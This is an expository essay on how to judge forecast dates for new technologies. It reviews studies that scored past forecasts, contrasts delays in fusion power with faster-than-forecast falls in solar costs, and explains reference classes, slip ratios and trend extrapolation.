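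Repeating the discount under different names lowers the probability more than it seems to. The likelihood ratio of two thirds from the earlier example, in which experts find a proposal absurd, reduces 8 per cent to 5.5 per cent when applied once. If the reader applies it once because AGI would be unprecedented, again because growth has never been that fast, and a third time because it sounds like science fiction, she ends at 2.5 per cent. All three reasons describe the same fact, that AGI would be unlike anything people are used to, and even the first discount was a mistake if her prior already accounted for that fact.

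Davidson also allowed for difficulty when he chose *p*. AGI may require many separate breakthroughs, but his historical examples also needed many, so a reader shouldn't lower the estimate again for that reason. A reader who thinks AGI needs unusually many can choose a lower *p*, but then she shouldn't also multiply by the chance of each breakthrough.

Enthusiasts make the mistake in the other direction. The rapid growth of computation lifts the third count from 4 to 15 per cent, so someone who starts from 15 and then raises it because of that growth has counted the growth twice. It is also a mistake to multiply the priors from different angles together. The rarity of important centuries, the years of failed research and the record of economic growth are alternative starting points, and they partly measure the same thing.

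Lowering the probability further is legitimate only if the reason is something the prior left out. With Davidson's prior, that could be a physical limit on computation, or evidence that AI systems have stopped improving. Writing down what went into the prior before reading the case for the forecast is useful, because afterwards a doubt that the prior already includes can easily feel new.

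## Check how forecast dates have compared with what happened

Davidson based his prior on how long past projects had taken, regardless of what anyone had forecast. A reader judging a date claim also needs to know how often forecasters have named the right date, and whether their wrong dates were too early or too late. Several people have scored old forecasts, and their results range from 3 per cent right to 100 per cent, largely because they scored different kinds of forecast and defined "right" differently.

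### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel of eight people from science and industry rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 for something that might still happen. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred met that standard, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

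The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defence. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computers had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend, which they did not have for hibernation.

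Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser considered but rejected a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant a probability as low as 65 per cent. The book also lists 25 less likely possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener rated as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows odds of up to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first hundred innovations were likelier still.

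The 45 per cent figure is rough. The panellists disagreed widely about how many forecasts had come true, partly because some forecasts were as vague as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". A forecast could pass even if half the panel thought it had not happened yet, since four ratings of 1 and four of 3 average 2. The score also lumps together forecasts rated 3, which suggests that only the date was too early, and those rated 4 or 5, which suggests a more basic mistake. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts about the same hundred innovations, so we can't tell whether 45 per cent was better than an informed guess.

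### Why 14 per cent and 76 per cent can both be right

Two later studies appear to contradict each other. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those with longer horizons did. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 forecasts with even longer horizons and found an average accuracy of 0.76 out of 1.

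The two studies differ mainly in what they counted as a success. By Kott and Perconti's account, Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the named year. A technology forecast in 1995 for 2020 had a horizon of 25 years, so it had to arrive within seven and a half years of 2020. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so they would count an arrival in 2005 as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss.

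Both results could come from a single set of forecasts. Suppose forecasters in 1995 predict a hundred technologies for 2020. By the middle of 2012, 62 of them have arrived. Another 14 arrive by 2020, and the other 24 still have not arrived when the window closes in 2027. Kott and Perconti's rule gives 76 per cent and Fye's gives 14. Most of the dates were too late, but a reader who saw only the 14 per cent might assume the forecasters had been too hopeful.

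The fall from 38 to 14 per cent is also worse than it looks, because longer-range forecasts were allowed a larger error. A forecast made five years ahead had to be right to within 18 months, while one made 20 years ahead could be off by six years in either direction and still usually missed.

The studies differed in other ways too. Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the long horizons in the two studies hardly overlap. They also checked whether people had adopted a technology to the extent forecast. Kott and Perconti ignored adoption, because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it. They counted a system if anyone in the world had built it and proved it in tests, put it on sale, or used it even experimentally.

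Kott and Perconti took their forecasts from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel about a future war. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts using public information, with four to ten of them judging each one. Most verdicts were yes or no, but judges could give partial credit. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave more weight to those who knew the subject best.

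The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles. A gap that large is unlikely to have arisen by chance, and it matches what Albright found in a list 30 years older. Forecasts about sensing did best, at 0.95, and those about weapons for targets in plain view did worst, at 0.50.

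But the average of 0.76 is less impressive than it sounds. It excludes forecasts too vague to judge, and many of the rest were modest, such as that a mortar round would be precision guided. Some forecasts were also almost opposite, so one of them was bound to be right. For example, one forecaster expected laser weapons on aircraft by 2020 and another expected none, and forecasts of electromagnetic guns were split in the same way. The paper also reports a more generous measure, which counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to research that was progressing and still attracting money. By this measure 89 per cent of the forecasts were correct, but so were forecasts of fusion power in every decade since the 1950s.

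Neither study counts technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor weapons but missed the decisive one would still score 100 per cent.

### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's 7 per cent

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted to test people whose fame didn't depend on correct predictions, so he chose the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research gathered about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions and hired people to score them. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

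| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 per cent | 28 per cent |

Karnofsky left out ambiguous predictions when he calculated the percentage that were right. This choice matters most for Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do, of which 11 were right, 4 wrong and 8 ambiguous. Asimov was right 73 per cent of the time if we leave out the ambiguous predictions and 48 per cent if we count them as misses.

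Arb also rated how far each prediction departed from what people believed at the time. Among the harder ones, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, Asimov 10 and 11, and Heinlein 1 and 16. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

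Karnofsky concluded that Asimov was impressive, Heinlein poor and Clarke somewhere in between, and that the three together were mediocre but not hopeless. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), similarly found that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The scores depend partly on the scorer. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions they had in common, and generally scored more harshly. The scores are also of little use for judging dates, because most of the predictions had none and Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

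Luu scored professional futurists, and they did much worse. Of those with enough clear predictions to score, the trend-watcher Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right, Kurzweil 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. For comparison, Luu added some people he remembered as having good records, which he admitted was a biased way to choose them. The engineer Steve Yegge got 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Caplan's score shows that a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

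Scorers have disagreed widely about Kurzweil's record. He has claimed 86 per cent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. Luu got his 7 per cent from a list of predictions on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited to support that claim. Volunteers working with Stuart Armstrong scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 and found about as many true as false among those for 2009. Among those for 2019, 52 per cent were flatly false, and the false and weakly false outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one. The two sets are useful to compare because they share a forecaster and a year of writing. Kurzweil did much worse when he looked twice as far ahead, though he may also have made bolder claims about 2019.

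Luu blamed the failures on applying big ideas to everything. Kurzweil, for example, assumed that progress in almost every field was accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, a slip of 18 years in 15. Luu thought the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the worse ones used a few lucky hits to promote their next predictions.

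Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly about what a track record has to show. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can make surprising long-range predictions that are right often enough to take seriously, and a hit rate of 40 or 50 per cent satisfies him. He accepts that many past forecasters were far too confident. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was defending his own forecasts about AI. Luu wanted to know which forecasting methods deserve trust, and he found that those of well-known futurists do not. Neither man's figures would justify believing a futurist who claims to be 90 per cent sure.

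Muehlhauser returned to the question in a 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, and found mainly that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises. Forecasters seldom stated their predictions precisely enough to check or gave probabilities, and scorers usually had no simpler forecasting method to compare the predictions with.

### Which way the dates missed

None of these hit rates directly tests the rule that advocates expect technologies too soon. Most scorers asked only whether a technology had arrived by a certain year, so one that arrived 15 years early counted as a success. Testing the rule also requires recording whether each technology arrived before or after its forecast date.

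Two studies of expert surveys support the rule that forecast dates tend to be too early. In 2004 the economist Gunther Tichy examined a large Austrian survey about future technologies and found that the people who rated their own expertise highest were the most optimistic. In 2009 Franziska Brandes compared the answers to a British survey from the 1990s with what happened afterward and found that the experts tended to expect things too early. Tichy's evidence is less direct because he mostly compared experts with one another rather than with outcomes.

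The errors were milder for TechCast, a long-running forecasting project that predicts when 30 per cent of potential users in industrial countries will have adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti report that, by TechCast's own checks, its errors at a ten-year horizon averaged +3 and −1 years. The plus sign probably means that a technology arrived later than forecast, in which case TechCast's dates tended to be slightly too early.

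Forecasts for driverless cars did far worse. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, lists 20 target dates from forecasts made by 2017 by company executives and others in the industry. Eighteen had passed by the start of 2026, and nobody had met any of them. Brooks uses a strict standard, under which a taxi that sometimes asks a remote human for help is not driverless. A more lenient judge might count a few of the forecasts as merely late, but it's hard to see how anyone could conclude that they were too cautious.

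Brooks also scores his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time, but after eight years he judged that he had been "a little too optimistic". For example, he had said electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 the share was under 8.5 per cent.

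But most of Brooks's predictions could hardly fail by being too early. The tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* contain 36 "no earlier than" dates and only ten "by" dates. If he says that something will happen no earlier than 2027 and it happens in 2060, he counts the prediction as correct. He is open about this and describes some of his correct dates as probably "wildly optimistic". The "by" dates are a fairer test of the second rule, and some of them were too early. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies involved stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles, and the other paused in January 2026 to work on a Moon lander. He also expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second did not do so until 2024.

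### Seventy years of fusion dates

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. Physicists had reason to be hopeful, because fusion powers the sun and the United States had exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb less than three years earlier. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century, but no fusion power station exists yet.

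The dates for individual machines have slipped too. In 2006 the governments behind ITER, an experimental reactor in France, expected to switch it on in 2016. By 2024 they had moved the start of research to 2034. The slip ratio measures such delays by dividing the time a technology actually took by the time forecast for it. If the new date holds, ITER will have taken 28 years instead of ten, a slip ratio of 2.8. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, aimed by 2012 to produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser delivered to the fuel. It succeeded in December 2022. The reaction still released far less energy than the laser drew from the grid, so this scientific result did not provide a working power source.

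Some defenders of fusion reply that the forecasts depended on money that never came. A 1976 US government plan gave several dates for a demonstration plant, depending on the budget. The earliest was around 1990, and with the smallest budget there would never be a plant. Spending later fell below even that level. The missed date is therefore weak evidence against the plan, but people who repeat such a date usually leave out the budget it assumed. Predicting when fusion power will arrive requires forecasting the budget as well as the physics.

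Fusion is strong evidence that a whole field can go on for decades predicting dates that are too early. But it is only one technology, and people remember it because its forecasts kept failing. If we looked only at fields known for delay, we would overestimate how common delay is.

### Solar panels and other things that beat their dates

Forecasts of solar power's cost, by contrast, were too pessimistic. Rupert Way and colleagues, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections of how fast it would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large computer models that researchers use to plan for climate change. On average they predicted a fall of 2.6 per cent a year, and none predicted more than 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

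A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate of decline, 2.6 per cent a year. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year, so it cost about $20. At the average projected rate, the cost would not have fallen that far until about 2072, and even under the boldest projection it would not have done so before 2036.

In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared the actual 2019 costs of several energy technologies with forecasts from experts and from simple statistical methods that extend past trends. The statistical forecasts were closer, but both kinds underestimated progress in almost every technology, so solar was not the only one to progress faster than forecast.

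Solar panels are small, identical and made by the million, and their cost has fallen by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of total production. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere, followed by huge factories in China, made production double quickly. Many of the models included a minimum cost for solar. *Futurism's Track Record* advises forecasters to follow the inputs to innovation and not just the calendar, and for solar that input was the number of panels made.

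Brooks was usually too hopeful, but he underestimated how often SpaceX's Falcon 9, a rocket already in service, would fly. It had flown 46 times in eight years when he made his predictions. Eight years later the total was 582, a volume he "certainly did not foresee". In 2018 he also wrote that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like that. Brooks doesn't fully accept this as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where he asks, but those limits might matter less to a passenger who only wants a ride home.

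So the second rule is much more reliable for some forecasts than for others. Fusion reactors are huge, expensive and unlike anything before them, and engineers get few chances to learn from building them. Solar panels and Falcon 9 rockets already worked, and their makers then produced or flew them again and again. This distinction is useful but isn't always right. Electric cars also worked and were in production in 2018, but Americans bought far fewer than Brooks expected, while in Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, they made up 89 per cent of new cars in 2024.

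### Why advocates name early dates

Psychologists call one cause the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take even when similar tasks have overrun before. In one of the standard experiments, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they still predicted only 49 days on average.

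When the researchers recorded students thinking aloud about such predictions, the students talked mostly about their plans for the task and very little about how earlier tasks had gone. Plans leave out interruptions such as an illness or a broken computer. The students did not underestimate how long other people would take. If the same is true of technology, an engineer's date for her own machine should slip more than an outsider's date for it. The solar forecasts fit this, since the modellers weren't making the panels, but they also fit several other explanations.

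The theses' slip ratio of about 1.6 is no guide to how far a new technology will slip, because the students knew what a thesis was and that others had finished one. SpaceX already knew a good deal about rockets when it announced the larger Falcon Heavy in April 2011 and planned to fly it in 2013. It flew in February 2018, a slip ratio of about 3.5. Brooks used the rocket as an example shortly before that flight, but offered no theory beyond "It always takes longer than you think."

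Published dates can also be too early on average even if no expert is biased. Suppose a technology will take 20 years, and a third of experts expect it in 10 years, a third in 20 and a third in 30. Their average is right. But the experts who say 10 start companies and write books about it, half of those who say 20 do the same, and those who say 30 work on something else. The average date the public hears is then about 13 years away. This may partly explain what Tichy found, because the people who know most about a technology have usually chosen to work on it.

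Selection can also work in the other direction. If a magazine asks for comments on a strange proposal, the experts who consider it hopeless may be the most eager to reply. A reader should therefore consider which estimates were unlikely to reach her.

Money gives forecasters a further reason to name early dates. A founder who tells investors her product is four years away may get funding, while one who says 15 probably won't. Both may be sincere, but the first is more likely to still be in business and giving interviews. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, accuses promoters of using their promises to manipulate capital markets. Public laboratories face a similar pressure, because few governments want to pay for a result that will arrive several elections later. The pressure is weaker when a forecaster has nothing to sell, though a reputation as a visionary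 can still be valuable.

Finally, people see a demonstration and forecast wide use, which is closer to the mistake in Amara's law. Brooks thinks that people confuse four speeds:

- Research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can spread within months.
- A well-engineered product takes decades to reach most of its users, even if it is software that costs nothing to copy.
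- A technology needs more than fifty years of wide use to reshape an economy.

These are one experienced engineer's generalizations, and he supports them with good examples rather than a count. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway, at 90 kilometres an hour. The van had people inside, and it didn't have to pick up passengers or deal with a policeman directing traffic, but anyone who watched it might have expected driverless cars to be on sale by 2000. Almost forty years later, Waymo has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

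Even when the technology is ready, people can be slow to change. By 1996 engineers had defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, because the old one was going to run out of addresses. In 2010 the target for moving all traffic to IPv6 was 2012. In 2014, 99 per cent of traffic still used the old system, because engineers had found ways to make the old addresses go further. Brooks worked out that his methods would have led him to expect the change by about 2010.

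A reader of Brooks's article on the four speeds asked whether the intervals were getting shorter, now that products can spread so quickly. Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every technology he had described. He gave no measurements to support this, and the record of Falcon 9, whose growth he had praised in January, is a reason to look for them.

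## Correct a forecast date

For seventy years, fusion forecasters have named dates that were too early, while the price of solar panels fell much faster than models projected. A reader therefore can't correct every forecast by adding ten years. She should first find out what the date means, then use a reference class of similar forecasts to replace the single date with a range. She should adjust for what she knows about the case only after she has that range.

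### What the date means

A forecaster who says "2030" may mean that success by then is as likely as not, which makes 2030 the median. He may also mean that 2030 is the most likely single year, that nobody could do it sooner, or that it will happen by 2030 if somebody pays for all the work. The same engineer can give a different year for each meaning. She might consider 2030 the earliest possible date and 2033 the most likely year, but put the median at 2038, because projects can run decades late and only a few years early. If a newspaper prints only "2030" and the technology arrives in 2038, she will seem to have missed by eight years, although her median was right.

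To compare old forecasts of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median of a group of experts, and he had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or its end. If the technology arrives after exactly thirty years, the slip ratio is 2 if the forecast is read as a range, with its midpoint at fifteen years, and 1 if it is read as the end of the range.

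A date that depends on full funding needs a separate estimate of the chance of full funding. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of success by 2030 with full funding and 10 per cent without it, and a reader thinks the chance of full funding is 30 per cent. The chance of success by 2030 is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25 per cent. Experts often leave such conditions unstated. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that experts tend to assume normal conditions, and say that "all bets are off" if there is a war or a depression.

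### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways to estimate how long a project will take. Planners can examine its parts and possible difficulties, or they can look at how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call these the inside view and the outside view. The inside view tends to produce early dates because a plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely. If ten independent problems could delay a building, and each has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Planners who know this often add time, but Kahneman and Tversky thought they rarely add enough because they stay too close to the original date.

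*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman saw this happen on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members each wrote down how long they needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams he had known. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, a slip ratio of about 4 if we take the middle of their estimates. The expert already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his own estimate, but he didn't use that knowledge.

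Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a method called reference-class forecasting. A planner finds a set of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Britain's transport ministry adopted the method in 2004 for construction costs. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had calculated from past rail projects that planners should add 40 per cent to a cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance.

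The first recorded use came that October, for a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a cost of about £320 million, which included a 25 per cent allowance for contingencies and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the ministry's percentages to the same base cost of £255 million. It got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. The promoters' figure was therefore too low even for an even chance, unless they had reason to expect better results than other rail builders. A higher estimate isn't necessarily a better one, though, and Kahneman and Tversky had warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedures.

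It is harder to find a reference class for a technology that nobody has demonstrated. Flyvbjerg acknowledges this and notes that most construction projects use familiar technology, even when the projects are new to the people building them. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no useful record to draw on. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing overruns instead of totals. A new aircraft and a new drug are such different products that the development cost of one is a poor guide to that of the other. But the percentage by which each project exceeds its budget depends partly on how realistic its planners are, and planners may be similarly realistic in both fields. The slip ratio applies the same idea to time.

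### Replace the date with a range

Suppose that a company announces in 2026 that it will have a new kind of machine working by 2030, and says this is its median date. The horizon is four years. A reader has collected similar announcements, and in this invented reference class:

- 20 per cent have a slip ratio of 1 or less;
- 30 per cent have one between 1 and 2;
- 25 per cent have one between 2 and 4;
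- 25 per cent have a higher one or never succeeded.

A slip ratio of 2 turns four years into eight, and a ratio of 4 turns them into sixteen. The machine therefore has a 20 per cent chance of working by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2042. The remaining 25 per cent is the chance that it works later or never. The reader's median date is 2034, four years later than the company's.

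The answer depends heavily on the class. The table adds two more invented ones, with the same announcement and the same four-year horizon.

| Reference class | By 2030 | By 2034 | By 2042 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The announcements above | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Improved versions of products already on sale | 45 per cent | 80 per cent | 95 per cent | 5 per cent |
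| Machines based on an effect seen only in a laboratory | 5 per cent | 15 per cent | 35 per cent | 65 per cent |

If the reader can't decide between the last two classes, she can give each half the weight. The combined figures are then 25 per cent by 2030, about 48 per cent by 2034 and 65 per cent by 2042. She should also report the separate rows, so that anyone who knows which class is right can use its row.

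A class should include unfinished projects. Suppose a reader finds twenty old forecasts, of which eight came true on time, four came true late, and eight have still not come true. If she drops the last eight because they have no final slip ratio, she will conclude that two thirds of such forecasts come true on time, when the figure is 40 per cent. She can include them without knowing their final ratios. For example, a forecast made in 2016 for 2021 that is still unfulfilled in 2026 has a slip ratio of more than 2.

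The forecasts in the class should also have horizons roughly similar to that of the new forecast, because short and long forecasts may not slip in the same proportion. A slip ratio of 4 turns two years into eight, which is common enough, but it turns 25 years into 100.

### Adjust for the particular case

Suppose the company already has a working prototype. The reader finds that, in her first class, 60 per cent of the projects with a slip ratio of 2 or less had a prototype when somebody named the date, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises the odds of success by 2034 from 1:1 to 2:1, or a 67 per cent chance. If, within each group, prototypes were equally common at every slip ratio, the chance of success rises to 27 per cent by 2030 and 83 per cent by 2042. But if she had included only projects with prototypes in the class, her original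 figures would already reflect this evidence.

Often the only specific evidence is an expert's impression. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving from the class average towards the expert's estimate in proportion to how well such experts predict. In their example, a publisher thinks a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. He believes that, given two manuscripts, he can tell which will sell more 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would get 50 per cent, so they convert his 80 per cent to a scale that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction:

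2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6

The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If his judgment were worthless, the estimate would be 4,000 however much he liked the book. Few forecasters of new technologies have a record that would let anyone calculate a figure like the 0.6, which is a reason to stay near the class average.

### When to use a trend instead

A reader can sometimes ignore the forecaster's date and calculate a new one from a measured trend. If performance doubles at a steady rate, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. A technology that needs 32 times today's performance needs five doublings, because 2⁵ is 32.

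| Performance needed | Doubling every six months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times today's | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 128 times today's | 3.5 years | 14 years |

The second row shows what happens if the technology needs four times the expected performance. The slip ratio is 1.4 in both columns, but the delay is one year in the first and four years in the second. So when progress is fast, even a large mistake about the requirement moves the date only a little. A mistake about the doubling time matters more. If doublings take a year instead of six months, the wait for 32 times today's performance grows from 2.5 years to five.

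A trend deserves more trust than a slip ratio if it measures whatever is holding the technology back, if somebody knows roughly what level is enough, and if the record is long compared with the time being forecast. Battery prices are a good measure for forecasting when electric cars will be cheap to make. It isn't clear what to measure for a robot that can do any housework, so a slip ratio with a wide range is better in that case. Even a good trend predicts only when the technology will perform well enough, and buyers may take much longer to adopt it.

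### How fast trend errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far such extrapolations go wrong. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one they pretended to be in some past year, took the average rate of change over the previous five years, extended it for up to 20 years, and compared the result with what happened. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts. The average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

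τ + τ²/*m*

where τ is the horizon in years and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, such as a shortage of materials, which add up over time. The second comes from having misjudged the trend at the start, a mistake that grows with every year.

With *m* at 5, the expression is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year one. Since these are squared errors, the typical error is about three times as large at 20 years as at five. A longer record of 16 years of changes lowers the figure for a 20-year forecast from 100 to 45, which makes the typical error a third smaller. The actual squared errors were about twice what this simple model predicted. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by adding to the model a tendency for an unusually good or bad year to affect the next one.

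They found that costs which fell faster also varied more from year to year, but this doesn't make the dates harder to predict. Their figures for solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10 per cent a year, imply that a ten-year forecast is typically off by about seven years of average progress. Transistor costs varied more but fell by about 40 per cent a year, so the same calculation gives an error of a little over two years. Even for solar, they could be fairly confident that costs would fall, with a probability of only about 5 per cent that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

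These results may make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster can't know in advance which technologies to drop. The data also covered only products that were already in production. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trends had predicted, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. So even dates calculated mechanically, without a promoter's bias, may be somewhat too early at long range.

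### Steady effort and new ideas

Nobody can predict a discovery by extending a trend, because discoveries take insight and not just grind, to use the terms Muehlhauser borrowed from Armstrong and Sotala. Grind can include a good deal of creative work, such as making a video game, and publishers often miss release dates but seldom by a ridiculous amount. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what the proof has to show. A technology can be even harder to forecast if it depends on an idea that nobody can describe yet.

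A forecast date is most useful when the forecaster can list the remaining work. Armstrong and Sotala criticized forecasts that AI will arrive when computers match the brain in some measure of computing power, because many of the forecasters never showed that computing power was all that was missing. Forecasters can use Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to estimate when the hardware will be ready, but not when programmers will have any new ideas they still need.

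When a technology does need a new idea, a chance per year shows the uncertainty better than a date. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 3 per cent chance each year that someone will find the idea, and that engineers will then need five years to build the machine. The chance of finding the idea within ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent, so the machine has about a 26 per cent chance of working within fifteen. The 3 per cent is a guess, which she can base on similar problems, as Davidson did for AI. The chance is higher if any one of several ideas would be enough, but Armstrong and Sotala note that she needs good grounds for believing that several would work.

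### Ask why the last forecast failed

The computer scientist Nick Szabo devised the test of asking a forecaster why the same forecast failed thirty years ago. In a good answer, the forecaster names the obstacle that stopped the earlier attempt and shows that it is gone. If electric aircraft failed in the past because batteries were too heavy, and light enough batteries are now on sale, the old failure is weak evidence against the new date. "We have much better computers now" is a poor answer unless slow computers were the obstacle, because forecasters could have said the same in almost any year since the 1950s.

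The answer also helps the reader choose a reference class. If the old obstacle is still there, the new forecast belongs with the earlier failed ones, and the field's own slip ratios apply. If the obstacle is gone, she can use a class of technologies at a similar stage of development. The test doesn't help with a technology that nobody was predicting thirty years ago, and passing it doesn't rule out further obstacles.

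### Mistakes in correcting a date

The choice of class gives a biased reader the most room to get the answer she wants. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls this choice "both art and science". *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) gives an example from Edinburgh, where planners in 2005 classified a tram line as standard civil engineering, a category that contained just three projects in the study they used, all of them roads. This gave them a starting allowance of 44 per cent for optimism, while the category for unusual projects would have given them 66. They then cut the 44 to 24 because they believed they were managing the risks well, and by 2007 they had dropped the separate allowance altogether. The tram overran its budget by 52 per cent after inflation.

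Flyvbjerg judged the planners partly by figures he had produced himself, but comparing a tram only with roads is hard to defend when railway data was available. Readers can guard against this mistake by writing down two or three plausible reference classes before calculating anything and then reporting the results for all of them.

A reader can also mistakenly correct a date that its author has already corrected. Suppose an engineer privately expects to finish in 2028 but announces 2030 to be safe. If the reader's slip ratios come from engineers' private estimates, she should apply them to 2028, because applying them to 2030 would count the delay twice. If they come from public announcements, she should use 2030. British guidance on construction costs deals with the same problem. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, planners of a rail project at the earliest stage add 66 per cent for optimism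 and nothing for specific risks. Once they have a detailed design and have priced the risks, they add that price and only 6 per cent for optimism.

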